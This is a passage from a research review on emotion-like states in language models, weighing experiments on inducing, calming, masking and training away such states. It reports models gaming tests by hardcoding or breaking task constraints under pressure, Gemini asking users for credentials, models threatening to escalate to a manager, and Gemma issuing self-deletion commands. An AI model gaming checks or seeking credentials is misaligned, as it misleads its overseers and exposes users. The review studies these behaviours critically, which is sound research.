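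The study also can't show what would happen if the model had to write neutrally, because its outcome partly measures tone. A judge model rated free-text replies on eight items, four of which were encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone. An instruction to write flatly would lower those four ratings even if the advice stayed the same, so the effect of distress would appear to shrink. The other four items, such as warnings about money, are closer to the substance of the advice. A forced choice between "quit now" and "wait six months" would be a better outcome measure, with the eight-item score alongside it as a check on the wording.

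### Pressure, permission and keywords

Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, four coding tasks that are impossible as stated, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time without a loop. After the first attempt, the model received its test results with one of eight follow-up messages and tried again. The table shows six of the eight messages, with 20 runs each.

| Follow-up message | Shortcut words | Honesty words | Passed all visible tests | Passed visible but not all hidden tests |
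|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shame | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pressure | 11 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Shortcut words such as "hardcode" appeared in 11 of 20 runs after the pressure message and in 3 of 20 after the urgent one. The pressure message permits shortcuts, since it says that only the visible tests count and that a narrow shortcut is acceptable, so the higher count doesn't show that pressure itself makes a model cheat. The urgent message, which describes a system that is down and people who are losing time, is arguably more emotional but had a much smaller effect.

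Results from the other eight messages support the same conclusion. Three of them (pressure, urgency and threat) steer the model toward the visible tests or inputs, and together they produced shortcut words in 16 of 60 runs. The remaining five, which include shaming the model and telling it that senior leadership is watching, produced none in 100 runs. Usman likewise concludes that explicit permission is a stronger trigger than general stress. An experiment to separate the effects of permission and emotion would need a calm message that permits the shortcut and an emotional message that forbids it.

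The word counts are also flawed because the messages themselves contain some of the counted words. The pressure message contains "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which are both on the list of shortcut phrases, so a reply that repeats the user's instruction counts as evidence of cheating. The calm message contains "cannot" and "general case", which are on the honesty list, so part of the model's apparent honesty may also be repetition.

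Restricting the wording would distort these counts further. The replies began with a rationale of one to three sentences, so if the model could write only uncommented code, the effect of pressure would seem to fall from 11 runs to about none. A request for plain technical language might make the effect seem larger, because "hardcoded" and "special case" are ordinary technical terms.

The test results don't depend on vocabulary, but they give a much weaker signal. Passing the visible tests and failing a hidden one is the typical sign of a program that handles only the visible cases. This happened in 3 of 20 runs after the pressure message and in none after the calm one, a difference that chance would produce fairly often (p ≈ 0.23).

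After the approval message, which said that the whole team was watching, the model passed all the visible tests in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 after the calm message (p ≈ 0.003). In 9 runs it also passed all the hidden tests. Since the tasks are impossible as stated, those programs almost certainly broke one of the restrictions, for instance by using a loop. A keyword search would miss this because the model used neither shortcut words nor honesty words.

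Even that result may have little to do with emotion, because the calm message says that nobody can satisfy the constraint and asks for the most truthful answer. That is a good reason to stop trying to pass the tests. The right baseline would be a message that only reports the test results and asks for another attempt.

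## Telling a model to be calm or neutral

Many of the texts that researchers use to calm a model have the same problem as the calm message in the coding experiment. They change how the model should understand its situation as well as how it writes. An instruction to use neutral wording concerns only the writing.

No published study appears to induce an affect-like state, tell the model to use neutral wording, and then score its choices, refusals or accuracy. The closest studies each do only part of this.

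*Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making* tested how an anxiety induction affects models' choices. Three models, including ChatGPT-5, shopped for groceries on budgets of $27, $54 and $108, before and after exposure to traumatic stories. Across 2,250 runs, the stories made the baskets less healthy for every model and budget. The drop was 0.08 to 0.13 points on the study's health score, or 1.07 to 2.05 standard deviations. The standardized effects look large because repeated runs of one model on one task tend to be alike, which makes the standard deviation small.

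The study's abstract mentions no neutral story for comparison, so any long story might have changed the shopping. It also mentions no attempt to calm the models or flatten their wording. Adding a neutral story and an instruction to use neutral wording would test whether the emotional story still affects shopping when the model suppresses emotional wording. A shopping basket would be a good outcome to measure because it contains no emotional words to suppress.

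### Reassuring Gemma

Soligo and colleagues needed calm answers from Gemma 3 27B to use as training examples, so they added reassurance to conversations about impossible number puzzles. The first message included the line "You don't take it personally when puzzles are tricky". Later rejections ended with encouragement such as "whether you find a solution or prove it's impossible, both are wins!"

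In three-turn conversations, the reassurance reduced Gemma's mean frustration from 4.3 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. But 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more, a higher share than any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families reached without reassurance. The judge model scored each response by its most negative quote, so some of these responses may be calm apart from a single outburst.

The quoted lines present the rejections as a normal part of solving puzzles and don't mention how Gemma should write, so they are much closer to reappraisal than to suppression. A test of masking has to change only the display of emotion and leave the meaning of the rejections the same.

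Suppose Soligo and colleagues had also offered Gemma a bet, and reassurance had returned its betting to normal. This result would be compatible with both masking and surface imitation. It would also be expected if Gemma was just responding to the facts of the task, because the reassurance changes those facts. One of the puzzle prompts states that the puzzle has a valid solution, and the reassurance lets Gemma conclude that it doesn't. Being allowed to conclude that an impossible task is impossible might by itself explain much of the drop in frustration.

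A shift in betting that persisted after reassurance would be more interesting, because reassurance is an attempt to remove the shift's cause as well as its expression.

Soligo and colleagues also told Gemma that it was naturally calm, which assigns it a disposition. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of simulated crowds, suggests what effect this can have. An agent with a neurotic disposition and one with a stable disposition each perceived the same alarm scene 40 times. Average arousal was 0.80 for the neurotic agent and 0.37 for the stable one. The disposition therefore changed how the agent evaluated the scene, which happened before any choice about what to express.

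In a second test, both agents received the same panicked internal state. The neurotic agent showed a distressed face and moved in an agitated way every time, while the stable agent kept a neutral face and moved purposefully. The paper describes the stable agent as masking its state, but its movements were as composed as its face, so the result looks more like evidence that a calm persona changes how an agent acts as well as the expression it shows. The test is also fairly artificial, because the researchers supplied the panic directly instead of inducing it through events.

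The two kinds of instruction correspond to two strategies described in research on emotional labour, the work of managing feelings for a job. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) defines "surface acting" as showing a different emotion while the original one persists, and "deep acting" as changing the feeling through reframing or self-talk. Reassurance invites deep acting. The study examines which strategy a persona prefers, so it doesn't show how either one affects later choices, but its definitions could help researchers write one instruction that targets the displayed emotion and another that targets the feeling itself. An experiment on masking needs flat wording, so researchers would have to drop the study's requirement that surface-acting responses include an involuntary cue revealing the real feeling.

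### Relaxation exercises for GPT-4

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, tried to calm GPT-4 with mindfulness exercises. They measured its "anxiety" with a standard questionnaire for people, with 20 items, such as "I am tense," each rated from 1 to 4. Total scores range from 20 to 80, and a score of 45 or more counts as high anxiety in people. Ben-Zion and colleagues use the word "anxiety" metaphorically to describe GPT-4's answers.

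GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no added text. After a first-person account of a traumatic experience, such as a car accident or an ambush, the average rose to 67.8. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, it was 44.4. (The individual scores in the published table average 45.3, so there may be a small slip somewhere, but it makes no difference to the argument.)

So 37% of the rise remained after relaxation. That average hides a lot of variation between exercises:

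| Text before the questionnaire | Average score | Share of the rise remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | – |
| Traumatic account | 67.8 | 100% |
| Traumatic account, then an exercise GPT-4 wrote for chatbots | 35.6 | 13% |
| Traumatic account, then an exercise about the body | 41.4 | 29% |
| Traumatic account, then a winter scene | 54.0 | 63% |

Nobody knows why the exercise for chatbots worked best. It may have given GPT-4 the clearest cue about how a relaxed chatbot would answer.

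Ben-Zion and colleagues included a control that many studies of calming lack, replacing the relaxation exercise with a passage from a vacuum cleaner manual. The manual had little effect on the scores, so extra text alone doesn't explain the drop after the relaxation exercise. A neutral passage about two-chamber legislatures produced lower scores than any of the traumatic accounts.

Each questionnaire item went to GPT-4 in a separate prompt that repeated the account and the exercise before the item but left out GPT-4's answers to the other items. The rise therefore can't have come from its own distressed replies earlier in the context, as much of Gemma's frustration seems to have. Apart from excluding those replies, putting everything into one prompt may not matter much. When Soligo and colleagues put a whole conversation, including Gemma's earlier replies, into a single user message, 77%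 of responses still showed strong frustration by the eighth turn, about the same as in ordinary chat.

The scores are hard to interpret. A slow-breathing exercise is a second induction in the opposite direction, and a model asked to rate "I am tense" straight afterwards might answer as the person in the latest text would. But the earlier text still affected GPT-4's answers. After relaxation, the average was 61.6 for the military account and about 41 for the other four. Either a lingering state or competent reading of both texts would produce that pattern.

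Ben-Zion and colleagues hoped that relaxation would also make a model's behaviour less biased. *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023), the first version of a paper by Coda-Forno and colleagues, had found that GPT-3.5 showed more bias after anxious prompts than after happy ones. But Ben-Zion and colleagues did not measure bias or any other choice after the exercises, and the University of Zurich's announcement of their study lists the effect of emotional stability on performance as an open question. The obvious next step is to repeat the bias test after a traumatic account, with and without an exercise. This would need a newer model, because the GPT-4 version in the study dates from 2023.

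Even that experiment would test whether relaxation undoes an induction. It wouldn't test masking unless some runs left the induction alone and restricted only the wording.

### Activations after a command to calm down

*The Spite Doesn't Vanish* measures activations to avoid relying on models' unreliable self-reports. Across models of four architectures, activations after a command to calm down were roughly as far from baseline as after the emotional induction (the ratios of 0.77 to 1.12 mentioned earlier). Some models wrote things like "I'm approaching this calmly" while their activations were 1.2 to 1.5 times as far from baseline as during the emotional state. The paper calls this "output masking" and concludes that emotional states in language models have genuine inertia.

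The command is new text, and new text moves activations whether or not it relates to emotion. So the distance doesn't by itself measure the strength of an emotion, and this result is not strong evidence for the masking view.

A ratio of this kind has the form

‖h_command − h_baseline‖ / ‖h_emotion − h_baseline‖

where each h is a list of activations and the double bars mean the length of the difference between two lists. Here is an invented example with three directions instead of thousands:

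| | Frustration | Subject matter | Being told to calm down | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the induction | 3 | 4 | 0 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| After the command | 0 | 4 | 3 | √(16 + 9) = 5 |

The command has removed all of the frustration, but the ratio is 5/5 = 1. If the command had moved the activations by 4.5 in its own direction instead of 3, the ratio would be 1.2, and the model would seem to have become more emotional while describing itself as calm.

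Ratios above 1 are suspicious in themselves. The study reports a ratio of 2.13 for curiosity in Mistral-Nemo-12B, which can't be quite the same measure as the one that ran from 0.77 to 1.12 "across all emotions tested". The paper takes the high figure as a sign that positive emotions are harder to suppress. A simpler explanation is that the command to calm down moved the activations somewhere else, though it could have made the model twice as curious, since forbidden concepts sometimes rebound.

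The study also found the pattern in a model without the usual training on human feedback, and in TinyLlama, which has only 1.1 billion parameters. It concludes that the inertia comes from the architecture, not from training or scale. That fits the deflationary explanation at least as well, because activations in any language model depend on the text in its context.

Researchers could make the measurement more informative by measuring movement only along a frustration direction, which in the example falls from 3 to 0. They could also replace the command with an unrelated one of the same length, such as "use British spelling". If the distance from baseline is just as large with the unrelated command, it isn't specific evidence of resistance to calming.

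Even a high reading along the frustration direction might only reflect that someone was spiteful a moment ago, and the study's abstract reports no choices by the model that could show otherwise.

Telling a model to calm down is also a poor way to get neutral wording. The model can reply "I'm approaching this calmly", which is emotional wording because it names an emotional state. A model that followed an instruction to use neutral wording would answer without that sentence.

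### How long a user's emotion stays readable

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, measured how long emotional content stays readable in a model's activations without an instruction to remove it. They gave Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B short messages in the style of Reddit comments, each labelled with one of six emotions or as neutral. The models wrote replies of up to 512 tokens. Zhang and Zhong then used a probe to predict the emotion of the *user's* message from the activations at a given token of the reply and that token's position.

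Traces of the original emotion remained for hundreds of tokens in a test that ran to token 400, or very roughly 300 words. Anger and fear lasted longest. Joy, surprise and disgust faded quickly, even though the models represented disgust much like anger.

Zhang and Zhong stress that a readable signal doesn't imply that the model feels anything. The signal may not reflect an affect-like state either. A reply to an angry message often apologises or explains patiently for several paragraphs, while a reply to good news may offer congratulations and move on. Zhang and Zhong link the persistence of anger and fear to this kind of extended sympathetic reply, so the probe could be picking up what the reply is about. This could be tested by giving a text classifier the visible reply up to the same token. If the classifier identified the user's emotion as well as the probe did, the probe would have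 found nothing in the activations that wasn't already evident from the text.

The labels, which another model assigned, are also noisy. The paper's example of a message labeled *sad* is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

The finding that positive emotions fade faster seems to conflict with the claim in *The Spite Doesn't Vanish* that they are harder to suppress. The two may well be compatible, since one concerns a user's emotion during an ordinary reply and the other concerns total movement after a command. But anyone who cites both as evidence that emotions persist in models should explain why they rank positive and negative emotions in opposite order.

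In a separate experiment, Zhang and Zhong tested an instruction close to suppression. They placed "You always remain calm and composed." before the user's message and compared the replies with those given after "You are very emotional." and with no instruction. A judge model classified the emotion in each reply. The table shows how often angry messages got angry replies and fearful messages got fearful ones.

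| Instruction | Qwen, anger | Qwen, fear | LLaMA, anger | LLaMA, fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 40.2% | 15.5% | 37.2% |
| Calm | 5.7% | 31.5% | 14.0% | 42.5% |
| Emotional | 9.0% | 48.0% | 19.8% | 49.7% |

Zhang and Zhong describe the effect of the calm instruction as minimal, because the models already answered in a mostly professional tone. That description fits LLaMA, whose fearful replies became slightly more common, but in Qwen, angry replies to angry messages fell by about two thirds. A researcher using this instruction to suppress emotional wording would have to check that it worked for each model and emotion.

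The "emotional" instruction made Qwen's replies less angry as well. Its main effect on both models was to make their replies sadder. Qwen answered 95% of sad messages with sadness, up from 56%, and often replied sadly to messages that weren't sad.

Zhang and Zhong don't report how the calm instruction affects the probe readings. Testing this would take little work, because they have published their data and probing software. If the calm instruction made Qwen's angry replies rarer but left the user's anger equally readable at token 400, then the instruction would have changed the wording more than the representation. Adding a bet at the end of the reply would show whether the representation affects the model's choices. The probes would still be measuring the user's emotion, though, so a study of masking would need messages that put the model itself under pressure.

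### Instructions that mention emotion

The white bear experiments raised the possibility that an instruction about emotion could itself induce an affect-like state. The most direct evidence for this is weak because it comes from a post that the moderators of the online forum LessWrong rejected. The poster, called Mike, put 18 models through a simulated workday in which they needed sales data to finish a report, and the user kept putting them off until just before the deadline. This barely made the models sound upset.

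Mike then added an instruction to call the user "Michael" instead of "Mike" when upset. The user's messages stayed the same, but the models began to sound frustrated and threatened to go to the user's manager. Gemini 3.5 Flash asked for passwords or other credentials in about 6.6% of conversations, compared with almost none for the other models. Mike gives no separate rate for Gemini without the instruction, so it is unclear whether the instruction caused the requests.

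Telling a model what to do when upset is close to inviting it to act upset, and Mike acknowledges that the models may have been "method-acting". Character simulation easily explains the results, but they still matter for designing a neutral-wording instruction, because a single mention of being upset seems to have had more effect than a whole day of obstruction.

Tone and tactics also didn't match in some of these conversations. Claude models often used the upset name in messages that Mike judged firm but not upset, and in one case Claude warned the user of a difficult position with management. A judge that scored only emotional wording would have rated that message calm.

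## Training emotional words out of a model

An instruction to write neutrally is part of the prompt, so a model can react to it as it does to any other text. Developers can avoid this by training the model until it stops producing distressed wording under pressure, so that the prompt doesn't need to mention emotion or style. But training changes the model's weights, which may change much more than its wording.

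The studies of Gemma mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), the preference training mentioned earlier. Each training example is a conversation with two possible replies, one calm and one frustrated. For each pair, training lowers the quantity

L = −log σ(β[log(p(calm)/p₀(calm)) − log(p(frustrated)/p₀(frustrated))])

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. L falls when the calm reply gains probability relative to the frustrated one.

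This formula contains only the probabilities of text. A model that no longer gets into a frustrated state could reach the same L as one that merely stops writing about it, so we can't tell from the removal of the words which of the two the training produced.

### What the calm examples taught Gemma

Soligo and colleagues took their 280 calm replies from conversations in which they had reassured Gemma 3 27B. They kept only conversations that scored 0 or 1 for frustration at every turn, and deleted the reassurance from the prompts. The frustrated replies were to the same puzzles and were mostly mild. Of the 280 frustrated replies, 185 scored 3 out of 10, and only 33 scored 5 or more.

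One pass through these pairs cut the share of high-frustration replies (those scoring 5 or more) from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs contained only number puzzles, but the effect extended to factual questions and everyday requests. Scores didn't fall on tests of competition maths, graduate-level science, general reasoning or emotional understanding. When Soligo and colleagues instead trained Gemma to copy 650 calm replies, mixed with 500 ordinary examples, its frustration didn't fall, and one version of this training slightly increased it.

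The training was better at preventing outbursts than at ending them. Soligo and colleagues took replies that scored 7 or more, cut them off 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them and had several models continue them. The trained Gemma's continuations still scored 5 or more 38% of the time, less often than the original chat model's but about as often as the base model's. Surface imitation could easily explain this, since text that sounds desperate tends to continue that way. It is also possible that the training made the state harder to enter without removing it.

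The calm replies still contained emotional language. One that scored 0 includes the sentence "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase." Some also dealt with the puzzle differently from the frustrated replies. In a calm reply to an impossible coin puzzle, Gemma began to explain why there might be no solution, while in the frustrated reply it berated itself and went back to checking arithmetic.

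The reassurance behind the calm replies was closer to reappraisal than to suppression. Training on those replies without the reassurance may have taught Gemma to treat rejection as harmless by default. If so, the internal signs of frustration would probably fall too.

### Whether the internal signs fell

Soligo and colleagues looked for those signs in two ways. First, they varied which layers the training could change by using adapters, small sets of extra weights added to chosen layers while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters on the last 20 of Gemma's 62 layers weren't enough to calm it, but adapters on the last 30 worked nearly as well as adapters on every layer.

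Training only a small block of layers in the middle of the network also worked. Training just layers 25 to 30, or just layers 30 to 35, brought mean frustration below 1.1 on every evaluation. Training the neighbouring blocks (20 to 25 and 35 to 40) was slightly less effective, and training layers 40 to 50 had little effect.

The adapter results are evidence against a very shallow kind of masking, in which training only blocks emotional words just before output, because changing the late layers should then have been enough. They are less informative about a deeper kind. A model's middle layers may determine what kind of reply it will write, with the exact words chosen later. If so, training it to conceal frustration would also have to change the middle layers.

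The other method reads emotion from the activations. A language model ends with a step that turns its final activations into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same step to an earlier layer to see which words the activations already favour. Soligo and colleagues sorted emotion words in Gemma's vocabulary into anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear and sadness, which gave about 1,200 tokens. For each token they computed

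z = (logit − average logit) / standard deviation

with the average and standard deviation taken from 500 samples of ordinary chat, and then averaged z over all the tokens for an emotion. Because the scores of all tokens tend to rise and fall together during a conversation, they also removed the part that random tokens shared.

The researchers ran the same frustrated text through both models, so the trained model's readings couldn't be lower just because it had written something calmer. In one long conversation, the original model's anger reading averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. In the trained model, anger and sadness never averaged more than 0.2. Across 12 very frustrated conversations, the highest reading at any layer fell from about 1.5 in the original model to 0.5 in the trained one. The original model's readings were already raised 20 to 40 tokens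 before the first emotional words appeared.

That is fairly good evidence that the training changed more than the final choice of words. But the readout measures how much the activations favour emotional words, and the training penalised replies containing such words. If a model had learned to hide its frustration, its middle layers might also favour "frustrated" less, while whatever affects its decisions stayed the same. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect when the only ground truth is the sentiment of the text.

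A test of behaviour would help more. In Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment, the original Gemma broke a rule 16 percentage points more often after rejections than after neutral replies. If Gemma still showed the same difference after being trained out of emotional wording, the training would not have changed that behaviour.

### When a behaviour disappears along with the words

Soligo and colleagues didn't measure choices after training, but Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured one in the same model in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They rejected Gemma's answers for up to 20 turns and gave it a command to delete itself. They then counted how often Gemma wrote the command, without actually deleting the model.

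Their main method, a form of consistency training, teaches a model to respond under pressure as it would otherwise. They collected conversations in which Gemma had become very frustrated and paired each one with a calm reply that Gemma had given to the original question before any rejection. Another model adjusted the tone of some of these replies. They trained Gemma on 1,868 such examples and, for comparison, trained another copy on ordinary instructions.

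| Measure | Original Gemma | Ordinary instruction training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frustration at turn 20, everyday requests | 62.4% | 78.4% | 0% |
| Self-deletion, everyday requests | 42% | 18% | 2% |
| High frustration at turn 20, maths puzzles | 89.3% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Self-deletion, maths puzzles | 47% | 9% | 0% |

Consistency training removed the self-deletion behaviour almost as completely as the emotional words. But the self-deletion command isn't a very good test of masking. Shah reports in *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion* that Gemma's prompt allowed it to use the command if it got too frustrated. Using the command is therefore close to expressing frustration, so a model that had only learned not to express frustration would also stop using it.

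The training also replaced Gemma's whole reaction to rejection. In one example, after 13 rejections, the original model announced it was starting "self-termination protocols", while the trained model correctly solved a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. A model that has learned to answer as if nobody had objected has little reason to delete itself, whether or not anything like frustration remains.

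The copy with ordinary instruction training is more informative. On everyday requests, its responses showed high frustration more often than the original model's, but it deleted itself less than half as often. This is hard to explain if emotional wording produces the behaviour. It isn't masking either, because the emotional wording increased.

Gautam and colleagues had less success when they targeted Gemma's activations. They tried three methods that pushed the model's internal processing during a rejected conversation toward its processing of the original question. All three raised the rate of high frustration on everyday requests to between 85% and 90%. Gautam and colleagues write that self-deletion matched or exceeded its original rate, but their figures are lower in five of six comparisons. They think the methods failed because most of a rejected conversation has no counterpart in the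 original question, so the training had no clear target. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if researchers removed the state.

Before training anything, Shah tried removing the emotional words from the conversation. When Gemma had become frustrated by turn 5 or 10, Shah rewrote all its earlier replies in calm language, kept their factual content and resumed the rejections. Gemma's frustration score returned to 5 or more within five to seven turns. Shah concludes that Gemma regenerates its frustration from the situation rather than storing it in the earlier text. However, frustration takes about that long to build up in an ordinary conversation, so the rewriting may have reset the process. But a reset doesn't easily explain why frustration came back faster after more thorough rewriting.

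Training for calm can also change behaviour when no affect-like state has been induced. Gautam and colleagues tested their trained Gemma on harmful requests and reported a rise from 49% to 87%, in successful attacks according to the main text but in refusals according to the appendix. The rise was probably in refusals, because Shah's account agrees with the appendix, which also gives a refusal rate of 65% after ordinary instruction training. Either change is large enough that a study of refusals would also need to test the trained model without an induction.

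The newest Gemma models may be less useful for this kind of research. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah (2026) found that Gemma 4 becomes much less frustrated than Gemma 3 and never deletes itself. When they rewrote its first six replies to sound frustrated, its next replies were mostly calm again. Its private reasoning stayed analytical while its visible replies became more frustrated, but one would expect the opposite from a model hiding its feelings. The error bars on that comparison are wide, and Dhoot and Shah don't know what Google changed in training.

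### An experiment with a placebo

The Digital Grimace Scale experiment by ebt005, on the smaller Gemma 2 9B, is the best-controlled attempt to remove emotional words and see what remains. Its design was preregistered, meaning ebt005 fixed it before seeing the results.

Gemma answered 600 multiple-choice science questions. After each of its 573 correct answers, a hostile message falsely told it the answer was wrong. ebt005 then sampled about 3,500 replies, had a judge model score each for distress, and built two sets of preference pairs from them. In one set, the preferred reply was the less distressed one. In the placebo set, it was the one that was at least 40 words shorter, regardless of distress. Everything else about the training was the same.

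The placebo matters because any preference training on hostile conversations might reduce distress language, for instance by making replies shorter. That seems to have happened. On new questions, distress language fell by 65.8% after the distress training and by 34.2% after the placebo, so about half of the reduction may have had nothing to do with targeting distress. (The two figures add up to exactly 100%, which may be a coincidence or a reporting slip.)

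The main outcome was the answer margin. The model card doesn't define it, but in multiple-choice tests the term usually means the gap between the model's score for one answer and its score for the best alternative. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 90% and the runner-up 5%. On a log scale, the margin is ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.9. If a hostile message changes the probabilities to 60% and 30%, the margin falls by about 2.2, to ln(0.60/0.30) ≈ 0.7. The model is then less confident, even if it still picks the same answer.

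After the distress training, the gap in answer margin between hostile and neutral conversations was as large as in the original model. The training didn't change the margin in neutral conversations or reduce general ability. Distress language was the only one of the six outcomes that the distress training changed more than the placebo did.

This appears to be what masking predicts, because the distress words became rarer while the effect on the answers stayed the same. But the training fell short of its 80% target and left a third of the distress language in place. If that is enough to sustain the effect, surface imitation could still explain the result.

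There was also little distress to remove. The sampled replies averaged 1.4 out of 10, and none scored above 4. If this scale is comparable to Soligo and colleagues' scale, none of the replies would have counted as high frustration on theirs.

A more basic problem is that the hostile message, like any rejection, gave Gemma a reason to doubt its answer that training against distressed wording wouldn't remove. The gap in answer margin might therefore have stayed the same because it never depended on distress. Testing a polite message with the same false correction would show how much of the gap comes from hostility.

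ebt005 points out another complication. In 28% of the pairs for the distress training, the less distressed reply committed to an answer and the other didn't. The training may therefore have taught Gemma to commit as well as to sound calmer. This should, if anything, have made its answers firmer under hostile feedback, so it probably doesn't explain why the gap persisted. The placebo pairs had the same imbalance, in 34% of cases.

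### Why the two Gemma results need not conflict

Soligo and colleagues found that internal signs of emotion decreased along with the emotional wording, but ebt005 found that an effect on answers persisted after much of the wording was gone. Their experiments differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

| | Soligo and colleagues | ebt005 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 9B |
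| Pressure | Two to seven rejections | One hostile and false correction |
| Distress before training | 35% of replies scored 5 or more | No sampled reply scored above 4 |
| Source of the calm replies | Conversations with reassurance | Conversations with hostile feedback |
| Reduction | 99% of high-frustration replies | 65.8% of distress language |
| Measured afterwards | How far activations favour emotional words | How far one answer outscores another |

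The source of the calm replies may be the most important difference. Gemma 3 learned from replies it had written when rejection seemed harmless, while Gemma 2 learned from the calmer of its replies to the same hostile message. Training like Gemma 3's could plausibly change how a model processes rejection, while training like Gemma 2's could change mainly how the model writes about it.

Both results could hold for the same model. After training, its activations might no longer favour words like "frustrated" when a user rejects an answer, but the model might still lose confidence in that answer because the user said it was wrong. Measuring the answer margin in Soligo and colleagues' trained Gemma after polite and hostile corrections would test this.

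### Training models to express or deny feelings

If emotional wording can change without affecting behaviour, training should also be able to make a model express *more* feeling without changing what it does. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) came close to testing this with five small models. The researchers asked questions such as "Do you fear death?" and rewarded answers that expressed feelings, intentions and self-awareness, using the original model as the judge. They also trained a second copy of each model with the reward reversed, so that it learned to deny having feelings. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

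The table shows the range across the five models when the twin's score is subtracted from the expressive model's score.

| Test | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness on common misconceptions | −1.9 to −0.5 |
| Avoiding social bias when the text doesn't give the answer | −3.6 to −0.4 |
| Avoiding social bias when the text gives the answer | 0.0 to +1.5 |
| Correct answers in a test where users often state an opinion | +0.2 to +1.6 |
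| Changing an answer after "Are you sure?" | −0.4 to +2.9 |

The expressive models were less truthful than their twins in all five cases, and more biased when the text left the answer open. The differences are small but consistent in direction. Because the models were compared with their twins and not with the original model, training to express feelings may have made the expressive models slightly worse on these measures, or training to deny feelings may have made the twins slightly better.

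Four of the expressive models also moved further from the original than their twins, which could account for some of the loss in truthfulness. It can't explain the loss in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which moved less than its twin and lost the most truthfulness.

Ishikawa and colleagues interpret the increase in correct answers as resistance to users' opinions. But they counted only answers that a text-matching program could find in the reply, and the program found more answers from the expressive models. Some of the increase may therefore come from a more direct style. The experiment shows that training emotional expression can have side effects, but it included no induction, so we don't know whether a temporary state would affect choices more in an expressive model than in its twin.

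Many commercial models have already been trained to deny having feelings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used DPO to make a model affirm having thoughts and internal states, and this increased how often it correctly detected its internal states. Training the model to sound more certain, with affirmations and denials balanced, didn't have the same effect. The paper concludes that learned denial suppresses accurate detection.

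Ferrara is less optimistic about recovering such reports. Models could learn to report a pain state induced by steering, even when the text gave no hint of it. But this ability barely extended beyond the directions used in training, and many of the errors were reports of no state. These results don't suggest that untrained models have a general but unused ability to report their states. Training a model to deny its states may hide some accurate reports, but removing the denial won't necessarily produce a reliable account of any state that remains.

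*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) compares 115 models and finds that those prone to denying consciousness avoid its vocabulary but still tend to choose related themes when they write, such as erasure and in-between spaces. This is weak evidence that training removes only the vocabulary, because the study compares different models rather than one model before and after training. These themes may also be common in chat models' creative writing generally.

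In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers instead trained models mainly on a depressed person's choices, such as staying in bed, and not explicitly on feelings or inner monologue. The models also began to write about themselves in consistently negative language. The researchers suggest that this language helps a model predict what a depressed person does, which is essentially character simulation.

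These models would be useful for testing suppression because the researchers know that training instilled the choices first and the language followed. They could use DPO to remove the depressive language and check whether the models still choose to stay in bed. This would test a lasting disposition rather than a temporary state, but would avoid the problem in the Digital Grimace Scale experiment, where the hostile message gave the model an ordinary reason to change its behaviour.

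## Inducing a state without emotional text

Rejections, imagined scenes and traumatic stories all leave emotional text in the context when the model makes its choice, even if its own replies are unemotional. Steering avoids this problem because researchers can push a model's activations toward fear or pain while the prompt is about receipts or card games.

But steering directions come from emotional text too. Researchers usually build a direction by comparing two sets of passages, so it contains everything that differs between them. Stories about desperate people tend to involve deadlines and high stakes, so a "desperate" direction may also carry urgency. If a model starts to cut corners when steered along this direction, urgency alone might explain why.

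What a direction represents depends heavily on which control sentences the researchers subtract to build it. Tagliabue and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They built their "pain" direction by subtracting several kinds of control sentences, including some about fear and anger, and its similarity to a fear direction was only 0.12. When they subtracted only neutral sentences, the similarity to fear rose to 0.58, and the similarity to general negative emotion rose from 0.21 to 0.77.

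The usual control, a random direction of the same length, tests whether any push would have had the same effect. It can't rule out effects of urgency or topic, because a random direction carries neither. It may also disturb the model less than an emotional direction does, so Ferrara rescaled random directions until they changed the model's next-word probabilities as much as the pain direction did. To rule out urgency, researchers would have to steer with a direction for urgency that is unrelated to emotion.

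### Games and test questions

For *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, researchers built about 17,000 scenarios from seven economic games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some came from records of the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II, and others put people with ordinary jobs in the same kinds of dilemma.

The steering directions came from people's written accounts of emotional events. A language model rewrote the accounts in the same plain sentence form, so that accounts of anger and fear wouldn't differ in style. This mostly worked. A classifier given only the proportions of verbs, adjectives and other word types picked the right emotion out of six 27.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance.

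This check doesn't rule out effects of topic, though. Frightening events probably involve physical danger more often than disgusting ones do, so a fear direction might introduce the concept of physical danger into a decision about whether to trust a business partner.

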